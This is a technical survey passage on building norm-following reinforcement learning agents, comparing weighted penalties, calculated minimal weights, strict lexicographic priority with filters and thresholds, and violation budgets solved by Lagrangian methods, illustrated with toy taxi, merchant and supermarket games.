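Early work gave little attention to how large the ethical rewards should be. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, argued that reinforcement learning suits ethical decisions better than a fixed list of rules, because a learning agent can cope with situations that nobody foresaw. In their model, the correct ethical reward is a hidden fact about the world that the agent must infer from its observations. In Cake or Death, one of their test problems, the agent does not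 know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. Baking a cake earns 1 if cake is right, killing earns 3 if death is right, and everything else earns 0. The agent can learn which case holds, but a person has to set the sizes of the rewards.

Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, raised two objections to writing ethical rewards by hand. Nobody can list every situation that a shopping robot might meet, from a lost child to a wet floor, and what counts as right changes with the circumstances. They proposed comparing the agent with records of ordinary human behaviour, on the assumption that most people behave ethically whatever they happen to be doing. If the agent is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take, it receives the penalty

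$$-c_n \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{human}).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from people's. If the agent neglects an action people usually take, it gets a bonus of the same form for taking that action, with a separate factor $c_p$.

In one experiment, a robot had to cross a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk. It gained 20 reward for the milk and lost 1 for each step. The room also contained sixteen babies, five of them crying, who didn't affect the task reward. There were 48,620 equally short routes, so the robot could often treat the babies well without taking longer. With the extra signal, it learned to run into fewer quiet babies and comfort more of the crying ones. It even comforted more than the simulated people in the data, who were random walkers programmed to follow the two rules about babies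 95% of the time.

This method learns which actions to penalize, but the designer still has to choose $c_n$ and $c_p$. Wu and Lin tried different values and reported the best results. Later research also relied on guesswork. Neufeld and colleagues found the merchant's penalties by trial and error, and *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) uses a fixed penalty of 10 for each step with a violation. A guess can also pass a test and still be wrong. For example, the taxi's weight of 25 deterred speeding but not illegal stopping.

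### Finding the smallest weight that works

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, objected that nobody who combined rewards by weighting had guaranteed that the agent would learn to behave ethically. They wanted to calculate the weight instead of guessing it. Their method covers only the ethical embedding and assumes that somebody has already specified the ethical signal correctly.

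Their signal has a normative part, which penalizes violations, and an evaluative part, which rewards praiseworthy actions. An *ethical policy* achieves the best possible value on both. An *ethical-optimal policy* earns the most task reward of all ethical policies. They prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, if an ethical policy exists, then some weight on the signal makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal.

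If the signal contains only violations, the calculation is simple in principle. Let $\pi^*$ be the ethical-optimal policy. Another policy $\rho$ may earn more reward by committing more violations, so the weight must exceed the extra reward per extra violation for every such policy:

$$w > \max_{\rho}\; \frac{J_r(\rho) - J_r(\pi^*)}{J_c(\rho) - J_c(\pi^*)}.$$

$J_r$ and $J_c$ are again the expected discounted reward and number of violations. For the taxi, $\pi^*$ is driving at 50 kph, and the formula gives the same critical weight of 40.

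There are far too many policies to compare. With four actions in each of twenty states, more than a trillion policies take one fixed action per state. Most of them are not optimal at any weight. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the *convex hull* as the policies that maximise the weighted sum for some choice of weights. For the taxi, the hull contains only stopping on the road and driving at 50 kph. At every weight, driving at 30 kph scores less than driving at 50, and driving at 70 scores less than stopping.

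The algorithm of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues has three steps:

1. Compute the part of the convex hull that matters when the ethical weight is positive.
2. Select the policy on it with the best ethical value.
3. Find the smallest weight above which that policy beats all the others on the hull.

Almost all the work is in the first step, which uses *convex hull value iteration*, an algorithm that Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and repeatedly updates it to the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of whatever follows. The convex hull version stores a whole set of value pairs, such as (100, −1) and (60, 0), in which the first number is reward and the second is the violation signal. In each round, it does the following for every state:

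- For each action, it combines the sets of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
- It discounts the resulting pairs and adds the action's immediate reward and violation signal.
- It pools the pairs from all actions and discards any that no weight would make the best.

The algorithm therefore solves the problem for all weights at once, and the designer can choose the weight afterwards.

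*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* points out that trying different weights can only find policies on the hull. Suppose the taxi had another policy that earned 75 with 0.5 expected violations. Stopping on the road would score higher than this policy at any weight below 40, and driving at 50 kph would score higher at any weight above 40. At exactly 40, both of those would score 60 and the new policy only 55. A designer who wanted this compromise could not get it by adjusting the weight, because the taxi would switch directly from one extreme to the other at 40.

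Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small game about litter. An agent is walking to its destination when it finds garbage in its way. It can throw the garbage at another agent, which the norm forbids, or take it to a bin, which is praiseworthy but slower. Reaching the destination earns 20 and every other step costs 1. The ethical signal is −10 for hitting the other agent and +10 for using the bin. Three policies are on the hull:

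| Policy | Task value | Normative value | Evaluative value | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw garbage regardless of the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent, ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Discounting reduces the reward for using the bin to 2.4 at the start. At a weight of 0.7, the third policy scores $0.59 + 0.7 \times 2.4 = 2.27$, the same as the second, so any larger weight makes it the best. A weight of 0.24 is enough to enforce the norm itself, and the rest is needed to get the agent to do more than its duty.

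Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest a weight of 0.71, and a Q-learning agent trained in the resulting environment learned to use the bin. However, at 0.71 the best policy scores about 2.29 and the next best 2.27, so an agent with slightly inaccurate Q-values could choose the wrong one. A cautious designer would add a margin, because the smallest sufficient weight is safe only if the agent learns precisely.

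### Several norms in order of priority

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to several values that the designer ranks. In its main example, a car must avoid pedestrians (safety) and bumpy ground (comfort) on the way to its destination. Safety ranks above comfort, and comfort above arriving quickly. The hull contained fourteen policies. The policy optimized only for the task scored 10 on the task, −20 on comfort and −7.5 on safety. The ethical policy scored 6 on the task and had no violations. With the task weight fixed at 1, weights of 0.55 for safety and 0.75 for comfort were enough to make the ethical policy optimal.

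With several weights to find, the last step becomes a linear program, the standard problem of minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Solving it takes far less time than computing the hull. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues timed both in an artificial grid world with one dimension per objective and seven squares along each dimension. Computing the hull took about 6 seconds with four objectives, 49 seconds with five, 12 minutes with six and nearly 5 hours with seven. Even with seven, selecting the policy and solving the linear program took about a hundredth of a second. The hull contains the best policy for every possible ranking, so a designer who changes the ranking only has to repeat these last two steps and retrain the agent. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*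 that the behaviour their car learns depends on the order of the values.

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan apply this method to norms that automata monitor. They call the result *ordered normative restraining bolts*. The designer supplies a violation specification for each norm and a ranking of the norms, but no penalties. The agent learns one Q-function $Q_R$ for the task and one Q-function $Q_i$ for each norm, whose signal is −1 per violation. It then chooses the action that maximises

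$$Q_R(s,a) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, Q_i(s,a),$$

where $r_i$ is the penalty weight of norm $i$.

A program calculates these weights before training. It computes the convex hull and selects the policy $\pi^*$ that best follows the ranking. This policy has the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then the fewest of the second norm among the policies that remain, and so on. The program then solves

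$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & r_1 + \dots + r_N \\
\text{subject to}\quad & V_R(\pi^*) + \sum_i r_i V_i(\pi^*) \;\ge\; V_R(\pi) + \sum_i r_i V_i(\pi) + \varepsilon
\end{aligned}$$

for every other policy $\pi$ on the hull, with all weights positive. $V_R$ and $V_i$ are the policy's values for the task and for norm $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. If the agent always starts in the same state, the inequality only has to hold there.

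The 2023 version minimised the total score of $\pi^*$ instead. If $\pi^*$ breaks no norms, as in the car example, its score includes no penalties and is the same for all weights, so minimising it does not favour small weights. Minimising the sum of the weights avoids this problem.

Because each norm has its own Q-function, the agent can suspend a norm by leaving its term out of the sum. The designer may have to solve the linear program again, but doesn't have to recompute the hull. This takes much less computation than retraining, which the earlier restraining bolts required, but the resulting behaviour is not always the best available. Each Q-value is calculated as if the agent will follow its old policy after the next action. If a merchant has learned to avoid cutting wood and the ban ends, the Q-values include the benefit of cutting the next tree, but not the benefit of a new route through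 a forest, where the merchant could cut many trees.

### The travelling merchant

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan tested the method in the merchant game. In two of the three cases, the calculated weights can be compared directly with the penalties that Neufeld and colleagues had set by hand in 2024:

| Norms | Calculated weights | Penalties set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset; avoid dangerous areas | 15.5; 57.5 | 50 for the deadline, tested alone |
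| Avoid dangerous areas; unload the goods if attacked | 2.9; 67.7 | 5; 120 |
| Do not extract wood | 88.1 | 100 |

In the first case, the norms conflict because the only road to the market leads through a dangerous area. When the merchant had to obey only the ban on dangerous areas, it circled near its home until time ran out. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan then added the deadline and ranked it above the ban. The merchant crossed the first dangerous area and reached the market before sunset. It avoided a second dangerous area, although the path through it offered more resources.

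The second case contains a contrary-to-duty obligation. A merchant ought not to enter a dangerous area, but one who does and is attacked ought to give up its goods instead of fighting. The game forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so it could not stay at home. It unloaded its goods in the first area and avoided the second. The ranking made no difference here. The hand-set penalties had produced the same behaviour but were more than 1.7 times as large as necessary.

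The third case tests a change of norms. It reuses the ban on extracting wood and the exception for a merchant who has none, but the exception takes effect only after fifteen time steps. The exception has a weight of −88.1 to cancel the penalty. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second after the exception took effect, and then took no more.

### Why a higher-ranked norm can need a smaller weight

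In the first case, the deadline ranks above the ban on dangerous areas but has a much smaller weight, 15.5 against 57.5. The smaller weight can be enough because a weight only has to exceed what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, and the task reward may already encourage the agent to meet the deadline.

A simplified version with invented rewards and no discounting shows how this works. The merchant has three plans, and the weights are 17 for missing the deadline and 56 for each dangerous area entered:

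| Plan | Task reward | Deadlines missed | Dangerous areas entered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0 | 1 | 0 | −17 |
| Reach the market through one area | 40 | 0 | 1 | −16 |
| Reach the market through two areas | 95 | 0 | 2 | −17 |

The second plan follows the ranking, since it meets the deadline and enters as few dangerous areas as possible. Entering another area would earn 55 more, so the weight on danger must exceed 55. If that weight is 56, the deadline's weight must exceed 16 for the merchant to leave home, because the journey to the market earns 40. If the journey earned nothing and the detour through the second area still added 55, the deadline's weight would have to exceed 56.

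In the car example, safety also had a smaller weight than comfort, 0.55 against 0.75. Their ranking didn't matter in this case because the car could avoid both pedestrians and bumps. Each weight only had to outweigh the advantage of a faster journey.

A norm's weight also depends on the other norms. The ban on dangerous areas has a weight of 57.5 in the merchant's first case and only 2.9 in the second. This is probably because the merchant in the second case must give up its goods when attacked, so it has little to gain from entering a dangerous area, while in the first case it is allowed to fight and can keep them. A designer therefore can't calculate each norm's weight separately.

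The designer expresses how much each norm matters in the ranking, and the weighted penalties are a means of enforcing it. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan thus want much the same behaviour as supporters of strict priority, but they obtain it by maximising a single sum. If $w$ instead represented how bad a violation actually is, the agent would be allowed to violate a norm whenever the reward was high enough.

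### The cost of calculating the weights

Computing the weights for the merchant's first case, which had two norms in a small grid game, took about 2.5 hours on one core of a server processor and required up to 256 GB of memory. An ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory was enough for the other two cases. In the worst case, the hull contains as many policies as there are ways of choosing one action in every state, and each norm's automaton can multiply the number of states. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan call the computing requirements steep and suggest looking for other multi-objective methods. Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) describe the exact method for several agents as suitable only for small problems and propose a version that uses deep learning.

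Unlike Q-learning, convex hull value iteration also needs the transition probabilities, so a designer must already have a model of the environment to run it. The algorithm finds the desired policy before it calculates any weights, so a designer who controls the agent could install that policy directly instead of using the weights to make the agent learn it again. The weights are more useful when somebody else trains the agent and the designer controls only the penalties.

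## The case for strict priority

The algorithms in the previous section start from a ranking of norms and calculate weights that make an agent follow it. Supporters of strict priority use the ranking directly. The agent minimises violations first and uses reward only to choose among the options that remain, so no amount of reward can outweigh a violation.

### Duties without a price

Some duties seem to take strict priority over reward. A taxi driver should not run over a pedestrian to earn a fare of 100, and a larger fare would not change that. With a weighted penalty, however, a large enough fare always outweighs the harm. If the penalty is a million, any fare above a million is enough. The designer may know that nobody in the city pays that much, but the taxi's good behaviour then depends on fares staying below the penalty.

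Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give a philosophical reason for keeping reward and violations separate. Morality and self-interest are different standards, and the same act can be best for the agent and morally wrong. They argue that a learning agent needs a separate reward function for morality, because otherwise nobody can say which of its actions are morally right. Ranking the separate rewards suits this view better than blending them. However, they object to ranking moral values in the same order everywhere. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might matter more than a child's welfare. This objection applies to a fixed ranking among norms, not to the priority of norms over the task reward.

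Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, put the idea of a duty without a price into mathematical form. In standard expected utility theory, a person's preferences between gambles can be represented by a single number if they satisfy four axioms. One of these is continuity. If someone prefers $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$, then some gamble between $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$:

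$$\alpha p + (1-\alpha)\,r \approx q \quad \text{for some } \alpha \in [0,1].$$

Suppose a driver can take a safe trip for a fare of 60 or a trip for 100 that might kill a pedestrian. The continuity axiom implies that the driver would accept some probability of killing the pedestrian for the extra 40. Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity with an axiom called Safety First, under which any safe outcome is better than any gamble with a chance of catastrophe, however small.

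No single number can represent such preferences. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that the other three axioms still lead to expected utility, but with a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough when there is one kind of catastrophe. The agent first compares the probabilities of catastrophe, then compares expected rewards if those probabilities are equal. In this version a catastrophe ends the run, so a second one adds nothing. For parking offences, the first number must be a count of violations, which a more general theorem in the same paper allows.

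Combining ranked criteria into one reward can even reverse their ranking. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a system to generate scientific ideas and scores each idea on a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, only the primary items count towards its reward. Otherwise all nine count. With one point per item, an idea that meets all five primary items gets 5, while an idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones gets 7.

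Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that under a strict priority, in finite problems with discount factors below 1, some policy that takes one fixed action in each state is optimal from every starting state. With a violation budget, by contrast, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. They concede that a strict order is appropriate only when the objectives cannot be traded off, which may be less common in practice. Under Safety First, a one-in-a-billion difference in risk outweighs any reward, so the agent can become excessively cautious.

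### An order instead of an exchange rate

Strict priority also has a practical advantage, because objectives are often easier to rank than to weight. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that weights work well when every objective has a value in money, but that designers usually have to compare things like money, time and carbon emissions. Few people could say how many minutes of delay a collision is worth, but most can say at once whether avoiding collisions matters more than arriving on time.

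Weights are also hard to interpret. The merchant's deadline ranked above the ban on dangerous areas but had a much smaller weight, so someone who saw only the weights could easily get the ranking backwards.

A violation budget also requires a number, and the designer may have no basis for choosing it. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a designer who wants an agent to be as safe as possible without knowing how much safety the environment permits. No policy can satisfy a budget that is too small, and the agent may commit avoidable violations if the budget is too large. Under strict priority, the agent itself finds the lowest attainable level of violations.

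### Removing forbidden actions

The simplest way to enforce a strict priority is a compliance filter. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced one in 2021 called the *normative supervisor*, which contains the theorem prover described earlier. The agent first learns its task without any norms. Once it is in use, the supervisor intervenes at every step:

1. The prover derives the forbidden actions.
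2. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest $Q_R$.
3. If the norms forbid every action, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the norm system it violates and keeps only those with the fewest conflicts. Neufeld calls this the "lesser evil" submodule.

The supervisor needs no violation Q-values or further training. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) emphasise that an operator can change the norms without retraining the agent. The supervisor also records which norms applied when a violation occurred, so people can examine the incident and revise the norms.

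A *shield* is a related filter from research on safe reinforcement learning. Its designers write a safety requirement in temporal logic and compute the shield in advance from it and a simplified model of the environment. The model lets the shield block a move that is harmless now but leaves no safe move later. The supervisor has no model and checks only the current step, but it can apply norms that change while the agent is running. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the supervisor's logic also handles contrary-to-duty obligations, which the temporal logic used for shields cannot express properly.

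Neufeld illustrates the supervisor's main weakness with a self-driving car whose usual road crosses private property that it may not enter. The supervisor forbids nothing until the car reaches the boundary, and then the car has to turn back and look for another way. If the boundary is 5 minutes from the start and a lawful route from the start takes 12 minutes, the trip takes 22 minutes instead of 12. A shield would not necessarily help, because driving up to the boundary and turning back is safe. The effect also appeared in Neufeld's small Pac-Man game, where adding the supervisor to an ordinary Q-learning agent reduced the share of games won from 68.5% to 46.6%.

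The car takes the bad route because its designers added the filter after training. If the filter had operated during training, the car's Q-values would have accounted for having to turn back, and it would have learned to take the other road. Even then, the supervisor would not check for violations further ahead. If a lawful turn leads into a street from which every exit is forbidden, the supervisor lets the car in and only then selects the least serious violation.

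### Learning the filter from demonstrations

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little derive a filter from examples before the agent learns its task. The agent watches others who obey the norms. If they all take the same action in a state, the agent treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each of these as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden. During training, the agent must take the obligatory action where there is one and uses Q-learning only to choose among permitted actions.

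They tested this in a simulated supermarket with norms against shoplifting, collisions and blocking the exit, among other things. The first task was to fetch a shopping basket. From 1,000 demonstrations, the agent learned an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions in which it had to act, so it had a choice in at most 71. It reached the basket nearly every time from the start of training and broke no norms. An ordinary Q-learning agent that received a penalty for violations needed about 1,500 episodes to perform well. On the full shopping task, such an agent could commit more than 50 violations per episode early in training.

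The comparison leaves out the training that produced the demonstrations. The demonstrator for the basket task was itself a Q-learning agent, trained for 2,500 episodes with a weighted penalty of 50 per violation, and it broke norms while it was learning. In a real shop, people could provide the demonstrations instead.

Most of the 278 obligations are also just directions to walk in. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that their agent can mistake the best action for a duty. It can also treat a lawful action as forbidden when the demonstrators avoided it only because it was inefficient. More demonstrations can correct such mistakes by turning obligations into permissions.

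The method assumes that actions always succeed. If a shopper slips or another customer pushes it aside, it may end up in a position that no demonstrator visited, where it has no permitted action. Scheutz and Little suggest using more general duties in such cases. A second algorithm compared two complete shopping trips and inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put food in it, pay and go to the exit. A shopper in an unfamiliar position could still work towards the next of these duties. They point out that shields don't solve the problem either, because shields assume that every state offers a safe action.

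### Ranking actions by future violations

An agent can look further ahead if it ranks actions by $Q_V$, the violations it expects in the long run. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced lexicographic ordering to reinforcement learning in 1998. In their method, the designer could set a threshold for each objective except the last, and improvement above the threshold did not count. In 2011, Vamplew and colleagues published a simpler version, which became known as *thresholded lexicographic Q-learning*.

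Neufeld adapted it to norms. To choose an action, the agent first cuts off the violation values at a threshold $C$:

$$\mathit{CQ}_V(s,a) = \min\big(Q_V(s,a),\, C\big).$$

It then keeps the actions with the highest $\mathit{CQ}_V$ and, among those, takes the one with the highest $Q_R$. Neufeld sets $C = 0$, and since $Q_V$ is never positive, the cut-off changes nothing. The result is the strict priority from the taxi example. Neufeld shows that if a policy without violations exists, the agent's choices form the most rewarding such policy.

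This solves the private-road problem. All lawful routes have a $Q_V$ of 0, including the detour to the boundary and back. The agent calculates $Q_R$ assuming it will stay off private property, so the detour has a lower $Q_R$ than the direct lawful route, and the car takes the direct one.

A lower threshold makes the rule more permissive. With $C = -1$, all four options in the taxi example have the same $\mathit{CQ}_V$, so the taxi stops illegally to earn 100. With $C = -0.5$, it would choose the compromise from the previous section, which earned 75 with 0.5 expected violations and which no penalty weight could select.

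### Skalse and colleagues' algorithms

Comparing learned values exactly causes a practical problem. Suppose that two actions are equally lawful, but the agent's estimates of $Q_V$ are −0.001 and −0.003 because it has seen only a limited number of runs. Under an exact comparison, this error decides the matter and reward never plays a part. Skalse and colleagues therefore add a small tolerance $\tau$ and keep every action that is close to the best:

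$$E_\tau(s) = \{a \in A(s) : Q_V(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_V(s,a') - \tau\}.$$

For one violation signal and one task reward, their version of Q-learning updates the two estimates as follows, where $v$ is the violation signal at this step:

$$Q_V(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_V(s,a) + \alpha\big[v + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q_V(s',a')\big]$$

$$Q_R(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_R(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a' \in E_\tau(s')} Q_R(s',a')\big]$$

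The second maximum covers only actions that pass the violation test. Further objectives work the same way, each restricted by those above it. Skalse and colleagues describe the 1998 algorithm as the special case with $\tau = 0$.

They prove that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the problem is finite, rewards are bounded, either the discount factors are below 1 or every run ends, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must also keep trying every action, including forbidden ones, in every state, so the guarantee covers the agent's final policy, not its behavior during training.

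The last condition is that the tolerance $\tau$ must be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions. This is best read as the smallest nonzero difference, because a literal reading would rule out exact ties, which allow the second objective to matter. If one action leads to 0.02 expected violations and another to 0.05, a tolerance of 0.01 separates them and a tolerance of 0.04 does not. A designer generally cannot know these differences in advance.

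Skalse and colleagues also give a bound for when the tolerance is too large. In the limit, the agent's discounted violations exceed the minimum by at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma},$$

because it can give up $\tau$ again at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 could cost one full violation and a tolerance of 0.1 could cost ten. The designer can thus limit the damage without knowing anything else about the environment.

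Unlike the method of calculating weights from the convex hull, these algorithms don't need the transition probabilities. They also cope better with many objectives. In randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states, their learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards, while the time Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues needed to compute the hull multiplied with each added objective, though the two groups used different test problems. The update rules work with neural networks too, which is why Schiehl chose them to combine strict priority with a theorem prover's signal in games too large for a table of Q-values.

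Choosing from a list of actions is awkward when an action can be any steering angle. For such problems, Skalse and colleagues offer a second family of algorithms based on *policy gradients*. A policy gradient method skips the ranking of actions and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy, usually a neural network, in whichever direction improves its results. Let $K_V(\theta)$ and $K_R(\theta)$ be the policy's expected violation signal and reward, and let $k$ be the best violation value the agent has reached. The agent then has to solve

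$$\max_\theta K_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_V(\theta) \ge k - \tau.$$

It does so by maximising $K_R(\theta) + \lambda\,(K_V(\theta) - k + \tau)$. The algorithm adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a penalty weight, raising it while the policy commits more violations than the limit allows and lowering it, though never below zero, when the policy commits fewer. In effect, the agent learns the smallest feasible violation budget and then keeps to it. The algorithm can learn both objectives together because it updates the violation objective faster, so that objective has almost settled by the time the reward objective changes much.

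The guarantees for this family depend on which policy gradient method the agent uses. With A2C, the agent converges to a policy close to the best among similar policies. With PPO, it comes close to the best policy overall, but the proof relies on strong assumptions, and the gap disappears only as the neural networks become infinitely wide.

### How thresholds can go wrong

Ordinary Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. That continuation must depend only on the next state, not on how the agent got there. Tercan and Prabhu argue that thresholds break this condition.

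Suppose the taxi has two pick-ups and a threshold of $C = -1$, which is meant to allow one violation in total. At the first pick-up, stopping on the road has a $Q_V$ of −1, because the update for $Q_V$ assumes the fewest possible violations afterwards. This meets the threshold, so the taxi stops. At the second pick-up, $Q_V$ counts only violations from that point on, so stopping on the road again has a value of −1 and the taxi commits a second violation. Calculating $Q_V$ from the taxi's actual later choices would not fix this, because the taxi would then save its one violation for the last pick-up, even if stopping on the road at the first earned far more reward. Vamplew and colleagues had already found in 2011 that thresholds fail for objectives that collect reward along the way.

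One remedy is to add the missing history to the state, as the automata do for deadlines. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does this for an agent whose first objective is to minimise the highest single cost of a run. The algorithm stores the highest cost so far in the state. It then optimises the objectives one at a time, keeping at each stage only the actions within a small margin of the best. This would suit a designer who considers one serious violation worse than several minor ones.

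Tercan and Prabhu also discovered a new failure, in which an agent never reaches its goal. Their example is a maze where the first priority is to reach the goal and the second is to avoid bad squares. In a simplified version, the start and the goal are two moves apart with a bad square between them, and a detour around it takes four moves. The goal pays 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. At the start, the agent's options have these values for the first objective:

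| First move | Value for reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Onto the bad square | 0.9 |
| Stay put | 0.81 |
| Begin the detour | 0.729 |

Staying put has a high value because that value is based on the agent taking the shortest route on its next move. If the threshold is above 0.81, the agent crosses the bad square. If it is between 0.729 and 0.81, the agent stays where it is, because staying meets the threshold and avoids the bad square. A lower threshold allows the detour but also allows staying, so the agent has no reason to leave. Replacing the threshold with a fixed margin below the best value doesn't help, because any margin wide enough to allow the detour also allows staying. Without discounting, all three moves are worth 1 and the agent can stay put forever.

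The problem disappears if the second objective is to arrive quickly, because waiting then makes the agent do worse on that objective. Tercan and Prabhu think this explains why earlier experiments did not reveal the problem.

These findings weaken the case for strict priority over norms less than they might seem to. With a threshold of 0 and a signal that is never positive, Neufeld's agent has no allowance for violations that it could use twice, and Shakerinava and colleagues' theorem confirms that the usual reasoning about Q-values holds for a pure lexicographic order with discounting. Problems arise when a designer tolerates some violations or expresses a duty as a reward for achieving something. A penalty for missing a deadline is safer, provided that the state includes the time left, because waiting then lowers $Q_V$ as soon as it makes the deadline impossible to meet.

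### Protecting the higher objective during learning

For designers who do want thresholds, Tercan and Prabhu propose a policy gradient method, the *Lexicographic Projection Algorithm*. It needs no Bellman equation because it evaluates whole runs. At each update, it finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold and calculates the direction of policy change that would improve that objective fastest. If this direction would harm a more important objective, the algorithm adjusts it towards the direction that improves the more important one. If it cannot find a direction that avoids harming all the more important objectives, it stops.

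The update must bend enough that its angle to the direction that improves the higher objective is at most $90^\circ - \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a setting. With $\Delta = 0$, the update may be perpendicular to that direction. An infinitely small perpendicular step would be harmless, but a step of finite size can make the higher objective worse, so a positive $\Delta$ adds a margin of safety.

The results were mixed. In a maze where avoiding bad squares came first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of test episodes. When reaching the goal came first, a case where thresholded Q-learning fails, only 4 of 10 runs did. In a third test, the agent had to find a particular fruit in a tree of left and right turns, with six nutrients as its objectives. The new method succeeded with a suitable $\Delta$, while thresholded Q-learning and the version with $\Delta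 = 0$ failed. Tercan and Prabhu prove that the method makes steady progress only for smooth objectives with a single peak, which neural network policies rarely have.

*LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises both this algorithm and Skalse and colleagues' policy gradient method for requiring designers to set thresholds that match the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Its own method also projects gradients but balances the objectives automatically. The criticism weakens one of the main arguments for strict priority, that a designer can state the ranking without choosing any numbers, because most of the algorithms that learn the ranking still need a tolerance, a threshold or an angle.

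## The case for a violation budget

A weighted penalty requires a weight for violations, and most algorithms for strict priority require a tolerance. Supporters of a violation budget accept that the designer has to choose a number too, but they prefer to set how many violations the agent may commit, because people can understand that number. The agent then maximizes its reward within that limit.

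### From a budget to a penalty weight

Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, reduces such problems to a linear program when there are finitely many states. Instead of choosing a policy directly, the program chooses how often the agent does each thing. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $c(s,a)$ be the number of violations this causes. Then the problem is to

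$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d, \\
& \sum_{a} x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s,a,s')\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s',
\end{aligned}$$

with no $x(s,a)$ below zero. The last line ensures that the agent visits a state only as often as it starts there, with probability $\mu(s')$, or arrives from elsewhere. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ there.

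The linear program needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually lacks. Most learning methods therefore use the *Lagrangian*, which turns the budget into a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

We can see why this works by imagining an opponent who observes the policy and then picks the multiplier $\lambda$ that minimizes $\mathcal{L}$. If the policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower $\mathcal{L}$ without limit by raising $\lambda$. If the policy stays within the budget, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the reward $J_r(\pi)$. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the budget.

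Algorithms solve the problem in the opposite order. They find the best policy for a given $\lambda$, then adjust $\lambda$. According to Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that the change of order makes no difference to the optimal value. For a given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for all policies, so the agent simply maximises $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$. This is a weighted penalty with $w = \lambda$. After each round of learning, the algorithm updates the weight:

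$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The weight, or multiplier, rises while the agent exceeds its limit and falls otherwise, as in the policy gradient method of Skalse and colleagues. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast it changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

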